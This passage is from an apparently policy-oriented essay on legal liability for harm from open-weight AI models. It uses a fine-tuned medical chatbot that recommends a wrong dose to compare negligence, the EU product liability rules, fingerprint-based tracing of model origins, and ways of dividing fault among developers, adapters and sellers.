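A reporting law should require companies to report the facts quickly and leave blame for later, because a company that expects its report to be treated as an admission of fault has a reason to delay. The law should also cover more than the original developer. In the EU, model developers must report serious incidents only for models with systemic risk, so the developer in this example may not have to report anything. The adapter almost certainly doesn't, though rules on medical devices might apply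 to the software company. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't adequately deal with responsibility that is spread among many actors. A public body that investigates incidents would therefore need the power to request records from any company involved.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that links every AI agent to a legally responsible person or company. The registry would help investigators find businesses that register, but it would do little to identify someone who adapts a model anonymously. The paper lists participants outside the framework among the proposal's limits.

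Nobody can recall the medical model, but hosts can stop running it, the platform can remove it, and application companies can switch to another version. A company that announces the "recall" of an open-weight model should say which of these happened and how many customers it reached.

### How far to trust fingerprints and ancestry tests

If the adapter didn't name the medical model's parents, investigators may still be able to identify them from the model itself. Casper and colleagues review three kinds of technique for this and related purposes.

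| Technique | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint or watermark | The developer trains in an unusual response to a secret prompt, or hides a faint pattern in the weights | That a model came from a particular developer | Fine-tuning, merging or compression can make some marks undetectable |
| Ancestry test | Investigators compare two models' weights for similarities that independent training would not produce | That one model probably descends from the other, or that they share an ancestor | Merged models, different designs and deliberate disguise |
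| Proof of training | The developer keeps a cryptographic record of how it trained the model | That the developer left out certain data or followed a stated procedure | Too much computation for very large models at present |

Some hidden marks survive considerable tampering. But someone can train a new model on the old one's answers instead of copying its weights, or combine several kinds of modification. Casper and colleagues found no standard benchmark for how well marks survive realistic combinations, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. A developer that claims its mark is durable should therefore say which changes it tested.

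Comparing two models takes fairly little computing power, but searching a whole platform for a model's parents is much harder. Suppose an ancestry test wrongly links unrelated models once in every 1,000 comparisons. Testing the medical model against the three million models on Hugging Face would then produce about 3,000 false matches, while testing it against five plausible parents would have about a 0.5% chance of producing one. Investigators should first narrow the list with other evidence, such as the model's size, vocabulary and upload date. A court should also ask for the test's error rate on models modified in the same way as the one in the case.

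Even a reliable match has limited legal value. The patient's lawyers could prove that the medical model descends from the developer's, which the developer might not dispute, but they would need account records from the hosting platform to find out who adapted it.

Developers could make tracing easier by adding fingerprints to their models before release. In late 2025 Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten widely used families of language models and several image and video models, and found no mention of any technique for tracing a model's origin. Some developers may have used such techniques without saying so, but investigators can't look for a fingerprint they don't know about.

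### Claims for negligence

To win a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Showing that the software failed is not enough by itself. Reed and colleagues explain that responsibility for a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the company took.

The legal scholar Selbst argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. This is reasonable for a particular wrong answer, but Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Anyone who sells a medical chatbot can foresee that it might recommend a wrong dose.

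A company can't easily blame the chatbot either. In a 2024 case cited by Blycha and colleagues, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Contracts may provide more protection. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI providers use their terms of service to disclaim liability, and open-source licences usually contain similar disclaimers. These disclaimers may prevent the software company from suing the developer, but the patient never agreed to them.

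The larger obstacle for the patient is proof, because the patient has neither the software company's test results nor the developer's training records. A lawsuit against several companies in different countries could easily cost more than the patient would win.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability avoids part of this problem because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defective product caused the harm. US courts disagree about how far product liability applies to AI. Hilbert notes that most courts have examined particular design features, while at least one, in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, treated an entire chatbot as a product.

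EU law is clearer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Its preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. An official correction in May 2026 settled the wording on the start date.

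The company that makes a finished product is liable if the product is defective. If a component caused the defect, its maker can also be liable, and this could include the developer of a model inside a chatbot. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise concludes that those who deploy modified models bear product liability. The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model, and careful pre-release tests would be useful evidence.

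The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, this is to avoid hampering innovation and research. A volunteer who publishes a model as a hobby should therefore be safe from claims under the directive. But a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model.

It is less clear when a company that gives its weights away is acting commercially, since it may publish them to attract customers to a paid service. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial activity. The preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. Courts may decide that a model without its training code, or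 with a licence that forbids some uses, doesn't fit this description.

The directive also helps victims prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. This could be especially helpful when even the developer can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

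But the directive covers only some kinds of loss, mainly injuries and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It cites JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear their agents' losses. The patient who took the wrong dose could claim under the directive, while an investor who lost €100,000 through an agent's bad trades would have to rely on a contract or prove negligence.

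The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the case for a new law. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back. A Green MEP argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works well for a company that sells a medical chatbot, but less well for a volunteer who published a model for free.

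### Dividing a loss of €100,000

Suppose the patient's injury caused losses of €100,000 and a court divides the fault among three actors. The developer is 20% at fault because it knew that fine-tuning weakened the model's caution about doses but didn't warn anyone. The anonymous adapter, whom nobody can find, is 50% at fault for publishing a medical model without testing it. The software company is 30% at fault for failing to test the chatbot on questions about doses.

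Under proportional liability, each actor pays only its own share. The patient receives €20,000 from the developer and €30,000 from the software company, but does not recover the adapter's €50,000 share.

Under joint liability, the patient can claim the whole €100,000 from either company. That company can then try to recover the others' shares. If the software company pays, it can claim €20,000 from the developer, but it will probably have to bear the adapter's €50,000 as well as its own €30,000. Some legal systems would instead split the missing share between the two remaining companies in proportion to their fault:

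share of the loss = own fault ÷ combined fault of everyone who can pay

The developer would bear 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%, and the software company would bear 60%.

| | Proportional liability | Joint liability, software company absorbs the missing share | Joint liability, companies split the missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | €20,000 | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| Adapter pays | €0 | €0 | €0 |
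| Software company pays | €30,000 | €80,000 | €60,000 |
| Patient receives | €50,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | €50,000 | €0 | €0 |

Joint liability protects the patient, but it can be harsh on the parties that can still pay. If the software company went bankrupt, the developer would owe €100,000, five times its share. Under proportional liability, the developer would still owe €20,000, and the patient would not recover the other €80,000.

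The EU directive allows victims to hold all liable companies jointly responsible, and mostly leaves it to national law how those companies share the cost. As an exception, a larger manufacturer that has agreed in its contract not to reclaim money from a small software supplier must keep that promise.

The directive could produce a different result from the negligence claim because it doesn't divide liability by fault. The software company would be liable for the entire loss if its chatbot was defective. The developer might owe nothing, either because it released the model outside a commercial activity or because the defect appeared only after the adapter's fine-tuning.

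### Proposals for dividing liability

The percentages in this example are invented, and a real court would struggle to justify such exact figures. Hilbert suggests grading each actor's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the results were. The theory starts from the deliberate choices people make at every stage of an AI system. They choose what the model should optimise, which data to train it on, where to deploy it, what to ask it, and whether to correct it when problems appear.

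In the patient's case, the adapter and the software company would bear most of the responsibility because both deliberately prepared the model for medical use. The developer, which had a more general purpose, would still be responsible for the model's basic abilities and for failures it already knew about. This division seems fair, and it prevents developers from escaping responsibility simply by making a model for many purposes.

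Intent is an awkward measure of carelessness, though. Nobody intended to recommend a dangerous dose, and the software company's main failure was an omission. Hilbert's theory also assumes that investigators can identify a person behind every choice, which they can't do when an adapter is anonymous. Hilbert accepts that how to divide responsibility among many contributors remains unsolved, and doesn't think existing law is enough to settle it.

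The four tests from Reed and colleagues, which include control and the capacity to prevent harm, handle omissions better, because the software company could have tested the chatbot regardless of its intent. European data protection law provides a partial precedent. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has held several organisations responsible for different parts of one chain of data processing, based on the influence each actually had. Contracts don't override the facts, and an organisation usually isn't responsible for stages it didn't influence. But regulators or courts first have to establish who influenced which stage, which can take years.

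A compromise between proportional and joint liability is to make only the main contributors liable for the full amount. Several US states do this by setting a minimum share of fault. With a minimum of 25%, the software company would be jointly liable and the developer would owe only its €20,000. The patient would still receive €100,000. But companies would argue over whether they were 24% or 26% at fault, even though nobody can measure fault that precisely.

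Compulsory insurance would help when a company is at fault but can't afford to pay. An insurer could also charge more to cover a chatbot built on a poorly documented model, giving the software company a reason to choose a better one. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) could discourage companies from using AI agents if they can't manage or insure the risk. Insurers may find coverage for open-weight models especially hard to price because any of the models' thousands of adapted versions could lead to a claim.

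A common fund could compensate victims when nobody else can pay. Hilbert suggests learning from environmental, vaccine and financial regulation when filling gaps in AI liability. In the US, for example, a tax on vaccines pays for a fund that compensates people with certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. An AI fund could collect money from companies that sell AI products. If it had to cover 100 unpaid shares of €50,000 each year, it would need €5 million a year, or €5,000 from each of 1,000 companies.

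If every company paid the same amount, careful ones would subsidise careless ones. The fund could reduce this problem by charging companies with more claims a higher rate. It also shouldn't relieve the software company of the adapter's €50,000. The company chose to build a medical product on a model from someone it couldn't identify, and making it pay would encourage it to choose more carefully next time.

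### Would developer liability end open release?

Open-weight developers have good reason to fear joint liability, because they earn nothing directly from most downloads and can't control what adapters do. Roughly 170,000 models are derived from Qwen. If one in 10,000 of them led to a claim like the patient's, and the original developer had to pay every claim in full, it would owe €1.7 million. Alibaba could afford that, but a university or a group of volunteers probably couldn't. Joint liability might leave open release to a few large companies, or to developers in countries where victims can't realistically sue.

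This is a strong argument against making developers pay for everyone else's mistakes, but a weaker one against making them pay for their own. In the patient's case, the developer could have avoided its share of the fault by adding a warning to the model's documentation. A developer can keep its liability for its own mistakes low by testing for common problems, reporting what it finds and responding to complaints.

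The argument against immunity for developers is that it would leave victims uncompensated, but that depends on how much other actors owe. If the developer were immune and the software company paid only its own share, the patient would receive €30,000. If the software company were liable for the full amount, the patient would receive €100,000 whether or not the developer was immune.

Immunity matters more when nobody has sold a product. For example, a man might make a fake nude picture of a colleague on his own computer. She can sue him, but he may have no money, and whoever adapted the image model may be anonymous. The original developer might be the only one able to pay. Being able to pay doesn't by itself make the developer responsible, especially if it filtered its data carefully and someone else later added the ability to make such images. But if it ignored simple, affordable precautions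 against this abuse, immunity would stop her from recovering damages for its carelessness.

We don't yet have good evidence on how many developers would stop publishing weights because of liability. The EU directive may provide some, but probably not for several years, because courts must first decide which open releases count as commercial. In the meantime, it would be reasonable to make companies that sell AI products fully liable to the people their products injure, while open-weight developers pay only for harm caused by their own fault. A common fund could then help victims like the woman in the fake picture, who have no company to claim from.
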